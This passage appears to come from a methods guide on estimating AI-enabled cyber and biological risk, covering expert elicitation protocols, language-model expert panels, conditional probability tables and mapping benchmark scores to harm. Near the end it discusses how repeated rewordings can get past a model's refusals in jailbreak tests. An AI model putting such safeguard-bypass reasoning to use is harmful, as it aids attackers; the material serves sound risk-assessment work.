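With the new wording, every answer at the lowest level was within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels. The Claude panel was still 1.7 times above the human median at the highest level, but Lorenz and Fritz attribute that gap to larger estimates of AI's effect rather than to the wording.

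Feedback between rounds had made the original misunderstanding worse. After the first round, the Claude panel received a summary with a mean of $254,000 and a remark that one estimate was notably higher. The panelist behind that estimate, the only one using the intended baseline, called itself an outlier and cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its answer and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

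Such a mistake can easily spread through a model. If an analyst treated $165,000 as the payment and applied the 30% payment rate again, the expected ransom would fall to about $50,000. Written explanations may not reveal the mistake. In the Claude panel, the models did the multiplication in their step-by-step reasoning but left it out of the explanations they submitted. Human experts leave no record of their intermediate steps, so before collecting answers, a modeler should ask each expert to restate the question and name their baseline.

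### Running the sessions

Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert receives the risk model and background information, does some simple calibration exercises, and then answers every question alone, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organizers collect the answers and look for the largest disagreements. They summarize the group with medians and then bring the experts together to discuss their reasons.
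3. **Estimate.** Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and answers again alone. Nobody has to change an answer or agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the second answers and invite the experts to comment on the result.

The discussion can show whether experts disagree about the facts or about the question. The disagreement about the number of criminal groups was partly factual. Some panelists argued that AI can't remove the main barrier for newcomers, which is winning acceptance from an established ransomware organization. One such organization, LockBit, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other panelists thought newcomers could do without such an organization by using old, freely available ransomware code.

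The experts could have had different methods in mind when they answered the question about spreading through a network. An AI system with modest skills might help attackers deceive employees, but only a much stronger one would help them exploit software flaws. The experts found it hard to average over both methods, and their estimates varied widely. A modeler who learns this in the discussion can split the question by method before the second round.

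IDEA is a modified version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In classical Delphi, the experts don't meet. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they revise their answers, and the process repeats until these settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to dominate. But written summaries are slow to reveal that two people have read a question differently. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

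The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces one distribution for the whole group. Experts first make private judgments, often a median and quartiles. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it. Agreeing on one distribution removes the need for a formula to combine the answers and forces the experts to confront their differences, but it takes a lot of meeting time. If each distribution took half an hour, the ransomware study's 50 questions would take 25 hours with all nine experts present. The agreed distribution may also hide remaining disagreement, whereas IDEA keeps each expert's final answer separate.

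### Whether discussion makes answers more accurate

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the method. Delphi groups generally did better than ordinary meetings and simple averages of individual answers, but not consistently better than other structured procedures. These results support some exchange of reasons between rounds, but they don't show which kind is best.

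Nobody knows the true values in the ransomware study, so it can't add to this evidence and can show only that the experts moved closer together. The spread of the human panel's answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Experts can converge because one of them shares a useful fact or because they defer to a majority that has misread the question, as the Claude panelist did.

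A modeler can test how discussion affects a particular panel by including a few seed questions, whose answers the modeler knows, in both rounds. If the errors on those questions shrink, the discussion probably helped with similar questions too. If they don't, the modeler could run the risk model with each round's answers and report both totals.

### From four numbers to a distribution

The four questions the ransomware panel answered about each value also come from the IDEA protocol. Giving the limits first makes experts think about both ends of the range before they settle on a best guess. For example, an expert might answer the backup question with a range of 10% to 40%, a best guess of 20% and 70% confidence.

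Another expert may give a range with 95% confidence, and the two ranges aren't comparable until the analyst converts them to the same level. The simplest method stretches each side in proportion to the confidence. To reach 90%:

lower limit = 20 − (20 − 10) × 90/70 ≈ 7%

upper limit = 20 + (40 − 20) × 90/70 ≈ 46%

The method is crude. It multiplies each distance by 1.29. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the correct factor would be 1.59, and the range would run from about 4% to 52%. Stretching can also produce impossible values. If an expert gives a best guess of 90% and an upper limit of 98% with 60% confidence, the upper limit stretches to 102%, and the analyst has to cut it back to 100%.

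Murray and colleagues fit a curve to the expert's numbers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that set its shape. They use a computer to find the parameters that give the closest match to the expert's answers. For the backup question, a beta distribution that peaks at 20% and has 70% of its weight between 10% and 40% has about 11% below that range and 19% above it. Because more of the weight lies on the high side, its mean is about 27%.

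For counts and dollar amounts they use a PERT distribution. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b, with its peak at the best guess m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

The computer searches for endpoints a and b that make the share of the distribution inside the expert's range equal to the expert's stated confidence. The expert's limits are themselves a and b only if the expert is 100% confident.

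### What happens when best guesses are modes

In both fits, the best guess is the mode, the single most likely value. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report the mode anyway and find it easier to estimate accurately than the mean. But average annual damage depends on means, and multiplying modes instead can give a very different total.

The baseline has a best guess of 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40, and 200 attempts per group, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the best guesses gives 2,000 attempts a year. Even if the ends of those ranges were the absolute limits, the PERT means would be 13.5 groups and 229 attempts per group, or about 3,100 attempts a year. With everything else unchanged, using these means would raise the baseline total from $102 million to about $158 million. Using means for some of the attack steps would lower the total. For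 example, gaining higher privileges has a best guess of 70% and a range from 25% to 90%, so its mean is probably below 70%.

A simulation that draws from the fitted distributions accounts for this, provided that each best guess was a mode. But an expert could also use "best guess" to mean an average. If the expert in the backup example meant 20% as an average, the fitted mean of 27% is about a third too high. The same error in three steps would make the product about two and a half times what it should be. To check, the analyst can show each expert the fitted curve and its mean and ask whether both look right. Asking for medians, as is common in SHELF, also removes the ambiguity.

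### How the nine-expert panel used the format

Murray and colleagues checked whether their experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between range width and the best guess's distance from the group mean. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always got wider as the distance grew, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

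A low value could be a sign of overconfidence, since someone who disagrees with eight colleagues usually has reason for doubt, but the expert could also know something the others don't. As Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group may be far from the truth, so the measure can't show whether anyone is well calibrated. The widths are also hard to compare, because Murray and colleagues used the gap between the highest and lowest figures without adjusting for how confident the expert was in that range. A range given with 60% confidence therefore counted the same as an equally wide one given with 95%.

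Two experts gave answers that looked like mistakes. One gave a value only a third of the baseline, which implied that AI would greatly hinder the attackers. The other gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI capability. Either answer could be sincere, since a tool that makes errors can slow people down and some steps may not depend on AI at all. A form that flags such answers on entry would let experts confirm or correct them.

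The experts disagreed more about counts and amounts than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same as AI capability rose. In the first round, their mean answer for the number of groups was 22 at the lowest AI level and 52 at the highest, against a baseline of 10. The written reasons could help explain such differences, but the experts left 13% blank, and the rest averaged 234 characters, roughly 40 words. With 50 questions in each round, a modeler might get more useful explanations by requiring them only for the values that most affect the total.

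## Filling a conditional probability table without asking for every row

Each two-state parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table, so three parents make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, and ten make 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the parents have s₁ to sₙ states and the node has c, then

numbers needed = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (c − 1).

The last factor is c − 1 because each row has to add up to 1.

Data rarely cover so many rows. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) describes a cardiovascular network with tables learned from 205,087 health records. It also cites a review of 69 environmental risk networks, of which 18 relied on expert judgment and learned no numbers from data, and 41 combined expert judgment with data.

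Long tables tire experts, and Das adds in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* that answers given far apart in a session may be inconsistent. Some rows also require probabilities for situations an expert can hardly picture, such as a company with very high morale, very little training and incompetent managers.

### A network limited by the size of its tables

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes networks for estimating whether AI has pushed cyber risk past a tolerable level, and sketches one for phishing. The nodes in that sketch include how well AI writes and how well email filters work, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Another possible node, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four states. Its parents might be how available AI tools with offensive abilities are and how well phishing detection works.

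If both parents also had four states, the table would have 16 rows and need 48 numbers. With four questions per number, as in the ransomware study, each expert would give 192 answers for this one node. A third four-state parent would raise the count from 48 numbers to 192, and a fourth would raise it to 768.

Jackson and colleagues list this exponential growth among the approach's limitations. According to the white paper, early networks will probably be small or medium-sized, and finding numbers for the nodes will probably be the most laborious task. A modeler who wants more than two or three parents per node will usually need a formula to fill in most of the rows.

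### Noisy-OR: causes that work separately

The noisy-OR formula suits a two-state node when any one of several causes can produce the effect. Each cause has a strength, the chance that it produces the effect when present. The effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it. A leak covers causes missing from the diagram.

Suppose an attacker can gain access by phishing (strength 0.3), a software flaw (0.5) or a stolen password (0.2), with a leak of 0.1. These figures are invented. If the attacker tries all three,

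P(access) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.748.

For the other rows, the modeler leaves out the factors for absent causes. Four numbers then fill all eight rows, and ten causes would take only 11 numbers:

| Routes the attacker tries | Chance of access |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.10 |
| Stolen password | 0.28 |
| Phishing | 0.37 |
| Software flaw | 0.55 |
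| Phishing and password | 0.496 |
| Flaw and password | 0.64 |
| Phishing and flaw | 0.685 |
| All three | 0.748 |

The wording of the question matters. An expert who has watched many phishing attempts would probably answer 0.37, because some of those attackers get in by an unlisted route. Entering 0.37 as the strength counts the leak twice. Making this mistake for all three causes would raise the last row from 0.748 to 0.816. The modeler can remove the leak from the answer by calculating 1 − (1 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.3.

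Noisy-OR assumes that a cause's chance of producing the effect doesn't depend on which other causes are present. Das cites a case where this is plausible, a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, argue that the assumption is usually too rigid to represent what experts believe about complex systems.

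Intrusions can violate noisy-OR's independence assumption in both directions. Without a leak term, the formula puts the chance of access from phishing and a software flaw together at 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If phishing supplies an account that makes the flaw much easier to exploit, the true value might be 0.9, and the estimate would be 28% too low. If the phishing emails instead prompt the company to patch its software, the true value might be 0.35, and the estimate would be nearly double that. Noisy-OR can't represent the second case, because adding a cause never lowers its result.

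Drury and colleagues suggest sorting the parents into groups. Causes within a group can interact in any way, and only the groups have to act independently. If phishing and the flaw form one group, the expert gives 0.3 for phishing alone, 0.5 for the flaw alone and 0.9 for both. With the password and the leak as before, trying everything gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.928. This takes five numbers instead of four. Ten two-state causes in five pairs would take 16, still far fewer than 1,024. (Experts' errors about these numbers may also be correlated, which is a separate problem.)

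### The AND, OR and CHOICE gates

Murray and colleagues build their models from three formulas of this kind, which they call gates. Their OR gate is noisy-OR with the leak set to zero. In the example, removing the leak barely changes the probability of success for an attacker who tries all three routes, lowering it from 0.748 to 0.72. But the probability for phishing alone falls from 0.37 to 0.30, and an attacker who uses none of the listed routes can never get in. A zero leak therefore distorts the result most when the listed routes are few or weak. It also leaves out new kinds of attack that AI might make possible, which a larger leak could otherwise represent.

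The AND gate is for steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access and deploying malicious code. The printed formula is

P(success) = p₁^x₁ × p₂^x₂ × … × pₘ^xₘ,

where xⱼ is 1 if the attacker has met requirement j and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the chance that meeting it is enough when all the others are met. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so a missing requirement drops out of the product as if the attacker had met it. With p = 0.8 for access and 0.5 for deployment, the formula gives:

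| Access gained? | Code deployed? | Printed formula | Correct value if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| No | No | 1 | 0 |

Under the printed formula, an attacker who had completed no sub-steps would be certain to succeed. This is probably a slip in notation, because Murray and colleagues state that success requires every sub-step. Replacing each factor with xⱼpⱼ makes the probability zero whenever a sub-step is missing, as they must have intended. The slip should not affect their totals for attack chains, which come from a separate formula that multiplies the success probabilities of all the steps. But anyone who copied the printed formula into a network program would get a badly wrong table.

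The CHOICE gate covers routes that exclude one another. For example, an attacker might smuggle data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but using both would risk exposure. Murray and colleagues describe this gate only in words. A natural formula weights each route's success rate by how often attackers choose it. If 70% choose the network route, which works 60% of the time, and 30% choose the insider, who succeeds 80% of the time, the result is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. An OR gate would give 0.92. Experts would also have to estimate the weights, and AI could change them without making either route easier.

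Whole attack paths can also be alternatives. Suppose two paths both require the same access step, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and each path then independently succeeds with probability 0.4. Treating the whole paths as independent, each with a 0.2 chance of success, gives a 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 chance that at least one succeeds. But both paths fail if access fails, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly.

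### Weighted sums and ranked nodes

Gates work for events that either happen or don't. Many nodes in a threshold network have ordered levels instead, and two common methods for filling their tables can give very different results.

Suppose phishing damage can be low, medium or high. Its parents are the strength of the available AI tools and the weakness of email defenses, each with the same three levels, so the table has nine rows.

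In Das's weighted sum algorithm, the expert first decides which parent states usually occur together and gives a distribution for each such combination. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To fill a row, the formula takes the distribution that goes with each parent's state and averages them:

P(level) = w₁ × P(level, given parent 1's state and the states that usually accompany it) + w₂ × P(level, given parent 2's state and the states that usually accompany it).

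Suppose the expert thinks matching levels of the two parents go together. When both parents are low, damage is low, medium or high with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. When both are high, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The weights are 0.6 for AI tools and 0.4 for defenses. In the row where tools are strong and defenses have little weakness, the probability of high damage is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50.

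The ranked nodes method places the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, with low in the bottom third and high in the top third. It combines the parents' positions, by a weighted mean or by a function that leans toward the highest or lowest parent, and spreads a bell curve around the result. With the same weights and the midpoint of each level, the mean is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.57. A curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1, then gives a very different row. (The full method averages over each parent's whole interval rather than using its midpoint.)

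| Method | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Ranked nodes | 6% | 69% | 25% |

The weighted sum has two peaks because it mixes two opposite situations. Das considers such a row a reasonable description of a confusing case. But the row also implies that damage will rarely be medium, which is a stronger claim than saying we don't know how much damage to expect. Ranked nodes instead treat strong tools and strong defenses as partly canceling. Someone who knows how phishing works has to decide which description is closer to reality.

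Weighted sums save the most questions when the parents' levels match. Das's example has three parents with five levels each, so the full table has 125 rows, but the expert needs to supply only five distributions and the weights. If the levels don't match, the expert may need to supply up to 15 distributions.

The method also has a serious limitation because it treats each parent's effect as independent of the other parents' states. Suppose an attack needs both a skilled group and a capable AI system, and succeeds 80% of the time with both and never with neither. Equal weights give a 40% chance of success with only one of them, when the correct answer is zero. Das justifies the method with a geometric argument that weighted sums resemble the way experts adjust between cases they know, but this doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

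### A comparison in a software organization

*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at a Brazilian research and development laboratory. One network estimated the value of proposed software features, and the other estimated the value of screen designs. Two professionals who knew the projects supplied the judgments for each network. Collecting the inputs for weighted sums took 93 minutes for six tables in the first network and 41 minutes for four tables in the second.

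The researchers then ran 15 invented scenarios for which the experts had stated the most likely result. Weighted sums matched the experts in 13 scenarios, and ranked nodes matched them in eight. These experts had helped build the networks, so the test measures agreement with their views rather than accuracy. The weaker result for ranked nodes may also reflect how the team set them up. Experts supplied rows only for extreme combinations, a specialist chose the function, and a program searched for weights that fit.

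When tested on real decisions from past meetings, both methods ranked options that the teams had chosen at or near the top, but their probabilities often differed widely. For one rejected design, weighted sums gave a 77% chance of low value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% chance of high value. For another, the two distributions overlapped by only 11%. These differences might not matter to a team picking a shortlist, but a risk model multiplies probabilities, so they would carry through to its total.

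Perkusich and colleagues cite an older comparison, with one expert on software effort, which found that ranked nodes needed fewer judgments but weighted sums were more accurate. Neither comparison involved attacks or AI.

### Interpolating between rows

The expert fills in a few rows, called anchors, and interpolation estimates the rest. Suppose the expert puts an intruder's chance of spreading at 0.1 in a well-defended company and 0.8 in one with three weaknesses: shared passwords, an undivided network and no monitoring at night. If the expert attributes 50%, 30% and 20% of the difference to these weaknesses, respectively, the estimate for a company with only shared passwords and no monitoring at night is 0.1 + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.59.

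A straight line between the best and worst rows misses sudden jumps. If intruders can't get far unless the network is undivided, the true figure for that company might be 0.15. Asking the expert for that row as a third anchor would reveal the problem. Anchors are therefore most useful at the two ends and where the expert expects a jump.

### Changing the diagram instead

Intermediate nodes can shrink a table without imposing a formula on the whole table. Suppose ten two-state parents are split into groups of three, three and four, and each group feeds a two-state summary node such as "defenses are weak". The summary tables have 8, 8 and 16 rows, and the final table has 8, for a total of 40 rows instead of 1,024. This works only if each summary captures everything about its group that matters to the final node. A company without backups and a company without monitoring might both count as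 weakly defended, but only the first would struggle to recover its data.

In the most extreme version that Drury and colleagues discuss, a fixed rule combines all the parents into one intermediate node. If that node and the final one have two states each, the expert need give only two probabilities. They consider this version too simple for most problems.

Removing a two-state parent halves the table. To check whether a parent is weak enough to remove, the modeler can ask how much it changes the answer when the other parents favor the attacker, and again when they don't. If the parent is removed, each remaining row should average over that parent's states, weighted by how common they are. For example, if intruders spread in 30% of companies with night monitoring and 45% of those without it, and two-thirds of companies have none, the combined row is 40%. Removing a parent through which AI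 could act is risky, even if its effect is small today. A parent that several nodes share should usually stay too, because it accounts for the correlation between them.

### When experts know only the order

Some experts can say which situation is more dangerous but not by how much. Druzdzel and van der Gaag, in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, turn such statements into inequalities. In their HIV example, the parents of infection are needle sharing, intercourse and condom use. The statement that needle sharing makes infection more likely becomes four inequalities, one for each combination of the other two parents. They then treat every distribution that satisfies the inequalities as equally likely and calculate what this implies for each number in the table.

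That last assumption can determine the answer. Suppose an expert says only that the chance of access is lowest with no route, higher with a stolen password, higher still with a software flaw, and highest with both. The method gives average probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, as it would for any four ordered rows, whatever the subject. If the expert adds that the highest value is at most 0.3, the averages fall to 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. For rare events, the modeler should therefore get at least one upper bound before converting an ordering into numbers.

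### Choosing a method and checking its rows

With up to three two-state parents, a modeler can usually ask for all eight rows. For larger tables, the choice depends mainly on how the parents act together:

| How the parents act | Method to try | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one cause is enough, and each works separately | Noisy-OR with a leak | Causes help or block one another |
| Some causes interact, but only within small groups | Noisy-OR between groups | Interactions across groups |
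| Every requirement must hold | AND gate, with zero for any missing requirement | Attackers may have a way around a requirement |
| The attacker picks one route | CHOICE gate with a weight for each route | AI changes which route attackers pick |
| Ordered levels that partly offset one another | Ranked nodes | The function and spread can decide the result |
| Ordered levels whose effects add up | Weighted sum | Combinations that matter more than their parts |
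| The expert knows a few cases well | Interpolation | Jumps between the anchor rows |

Whichever method fills the table, a few checks can expose a bad fit:

1. **Ask for some of the calculated rows directly.** Include one where the parents point in opposite directions and one that occurs often. If the expert says 0.9 for phishing plus a flaw and noisy-OR says 0.685, the two causes probably reinforce each other.
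2. **Change one parent at a time.** The probability should move in the direction the expert expects. If it moves the wrong way, either the row is wrong or the expert has in mind an interaction that the formula leaves out.
3. **Average the rows.** Suppose 50% of attackers use only phishing, 30% only a software flaw and 20% only a stolen password. The noisy-OR table then implies that 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 41% gain access. If the expert believes the overall rate is 20%, the rows or the shares need revision.
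4. **Compare the table with the expert's original answers.** When parents have different numbers of levels, Das's formula can replace a row the expert supplied with a different one.
5. **Look for two peaks.** Ask whether the outcome really tends to be extreme in that situation, or whether the formula has averaged two cases that never occur together.

When a check fails, the modeler can put the expert's direct answer into the table and run the model again. If the total barely changes, the original row can stay. If it changes a lot, that row is worth eliciting in full, and several such rows are a reason to choose another method.

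## Estimating harm given the results of capability evaluations

Most nodes in an AI risk model depend on how capable the attacker's AI system is, so the modeler has to divide capability into levels that experts can recognize. Modelers usually define a level by a risk indicator, such as the hardest benchmark task the system can solve, because each expert would picture a different system if the level were described only as "highly capable".

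### From a test result to a node's value

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues work through five steps:

1. Choose an indicator. The test should resemble the attack step, have the respect of researchers, and be hard enough that the best systems score well below the maximum. A few realistic tasks are better than thousands of multiple-choice questions, because nobody can easily picture what a score on the latter means for an attack.
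2. Rank the tasks by difficulty. Some benchmarks record how long people took. For others, a language model scores each task separately, then repeatedly picks the easiest task left, and finally does the same for the hardest. The modelers merge the three rankings by adding up each task's positions, and specialists check the result.
3. Pick about five levels. The modelers take tasks at equal intervals along the ranking, then swap some for neighbors that involve different skills.
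4. Ask for the node's value at each level. Experts assume that the system solves the chosen task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. They should consider what else such a system could do, not just the task itself.
5. Interpolate between the levels to get a value for any system in the range.

Interpolating between an expert's estimates requires choosing a scale for task length. Suppose an expert puts the chance of spreading through a network at 0.42 if the hardest task the system can complete takes people one hour, and at 0.50 if it takes four. For a two-hour task, a straight line in hours gives about 0.45. A scale that counts doublings of time gives 0.46, because two hours is halfway between one and four on that scale. The choice of scale matters more when the task lengths are far apart.

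### A pilot in which two panels disagreed

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the approach to a single node, the probability that a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software against a large company once the group's deceptive emails have worked. Forecasters in another study had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

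The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which the solver has to find hidden text by analyzing or breaking into a small program. The experts read about five of the puzzles and estimated the group's chance of success if each one were the hardest its AI system could solve. They worked in two panels during a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per puzzle to answer, discuss and revise. Their average final answers were:

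| Fastest human team's time | Panel A | Panel B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot with language models, they calculated that the average gap is 16.6 points. If nothing else in the risk model changed, damage would be 2.9 times the baseline with Panel A's answer for the hardest puzzle and 1.5 times the baseline with Panel B's.

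The question specified what the AI system could do in the test, but the panels disagreed about what that meant for a real attack. Panel A argued that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Panel B replied that real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few people know how to get the best out of an AI system. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this disagreement, and they recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

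The estimates use answers from only seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the other three, with three in Panel A and two in Panel B. The two Panel B experts gave identical final answers to those three puzzles, so a study with only that panel would have reported perfect agreement on them. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their answer each time because they saw the puzzles in order of increasing difficulty.

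### Whether AI systems pass tasks in one order

Asking about a system that can do "everything up to this level" assumes that all systems pass the tasks in the same order. Early Cybench results roughly fit this assumption. In a 2024 government test of five AI systems, each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles that had taken people up to 32 minutes, and the systems solved few harder ones. But a system that misses three of the 14 doesn't have an exact level.

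Suppose a system solves the first, second and fourth of the pilot's puzzles. It is at level 4 if judged by its hardest success, level 2 if judged by its unbroken run of successes, and level 3 if judged by the number it solved. Panel A's answers for those levels are 58%, 42% and 39%, respectively. Published scores are also hard to convert to a level because they are usually percentages, which don't show which puzzles the system solved. Murray and colleagues matched a system that had solved 55% of Cybench to one particular puzzle, but that match is exact only if the system had solved the easiest 55%.

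Panel A's answers also fell from 42% to 39% between the second and third puzzles, although a system at the third level can by definition do everything a system at the second level can. Two of the three experts who answered both questions lowered their estimates. One explained that the third puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity, so the "previous" AI system could be more useful for making malicious software. That expert was judging the third puzzle alone instead of everything the system could do. The ranking of the puzzles may also be flawed, because it relies on solve times, which depend on tedium as well as difficulty.

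The assumption is weaker still across different skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security firm, compared two OpenAI systems:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

A modeler who tied every attack step to the second row would raise the estimated chance of avoiding detection even though that skill had barely changed. Before using a single ranking of tasks by difficulty, the modeler can look at several systems' results and count how often a system fails an easier task but passes a harder one. If this happens often, the node needs a different indicator or two separate ones.

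The nine-in-ten rule can also hide useful abilities. A system that solves a task half the time counts as unable to do it, but an attacker who can make four independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for work done in private, such as writing code, where a failure doesn't alert anybody.

### Matching benchmarks to nodes

Murray and colleagues chose two of the roughly two dozen benchmarks they considered for their nine cyber models. They generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. They used BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them, but it has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they ranked its tasks with a language model and had a specialist check some of them.

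Neither benchmark measures social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or opening files. The modelers still tied the social engineering nodes to one of the two benchmarks, assuming that a system's technical skill gives some indication of its other abilities, and they list this as a limitation. They also tied the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack to a benchmark, so an expert had to estimate how many new groups would form if an AI system could solve a certain puzzle.

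Modelers who leave an unmeasured node at its baseline assume that AI doesn't affect it, and those who tie it to an unrelated benchmark assume that the two rise together. Running the model both ways is worthwhile. If experts in the invented ransomware example think a high Cybench score would raise the number of groups from 100 to 130, that judgment alone adds $12 million to the $40 million total, and readers should know that no test measured that increase in groups.

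The choice of tasks can also affect the slope. The nine human experts raised their estimates more steeply along the BountyBench levels than along the Cybench ones. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to its nodes, because its five chosen tasks cover a wider range of difficulty, or both.

### Four links between a score and harm

A high score leads to harm only if several other things are true, and each calls for different evidence:

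| Link | What the expert has to judge | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score to real ability | Would the system help with a real attack? | Uplift trials |
| Ability to availability | Can attackers get that help despite safeguards? | Attempts to bypass safeguards, tests of freely downloadable models |
| Availability to use | How many attackers would use it, and how well? | Incident reports, criminals' messages |
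| Use to harm | How much more damage would follow? | Loss records, studies of how defenders respond |

Suppose a new AI system does well on a test of moving through networks. In the invented model, attackers without AI succeed in spreading through a network in 40% of attempts. An expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the system's skill carries over to real networks, in which case it would raise the success rate from 40% to 60% for attackers who use it. Half of attackers can get past the safeguards, and 80% of those would use the system, so it would be used in 40% of attempts.

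If the skill carries over, the overall rate of spreading is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48, and annual damage rises from $40 million to $48 million. If it doesn't, damage stays at $40 million. Expected annual damage is therefore 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 40 = $44.8 million. An expert told to assume that the skill carries over and that everybody uses the system would give a rate of 0.6, which implies $60 million.

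The modeler also has to know which links the expert's answer already covers. If the expert had allowed for safeguards without saying so and answered 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the modeler then halved the effect again for the same reason, the average added damage would be $2.4 million instead of $4.8 million. The pilot avoided this double counting by telling experts to assume that the group could use the system's full abilities. The nine later models make the same assumption, so their totals are estimates of the harm if safeguards fail.

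OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, but an attacker's chance of getting help also depends on how many times they try and how many answers they need. Someone who tried 20 independent wordings of one request would have an 83% chance of at least one answer, while someone who needed an unbroken series of answers would nearly always fail. Attackers can also use models they can download and modify. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found such models about seven months behind the leading closed systems in one simulated attack. Safeguards on the leading systems may therefore delay this kind of help more than they prevent it.

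### Forecasts of biological risk given test results

Large biological attacks are too rare for researchers to estimate a success rate from past cases, so they have asked for forecasts conditional on test results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The institute also asked how various safeguards would change the risk.

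The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% covers all four links at once, so the two figures don't show which link the specialists thought mattered most. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, split the path into six numbers, for attacks by individuals or very small groups:

- how many people have a given level of education
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
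- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposed that a trial had found AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts had judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The trial result raises the share of graduates with the skill from about 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubled the share of graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year, a change that no laboratory trial could measure. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. The model makes the assumptions visible, but the answer is still imprecise, and Righetti's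 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

A later trial by the nonprofit Active Site measured how much AI helps with laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with either the internet alone or the internet and AI systems from mid-2025. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

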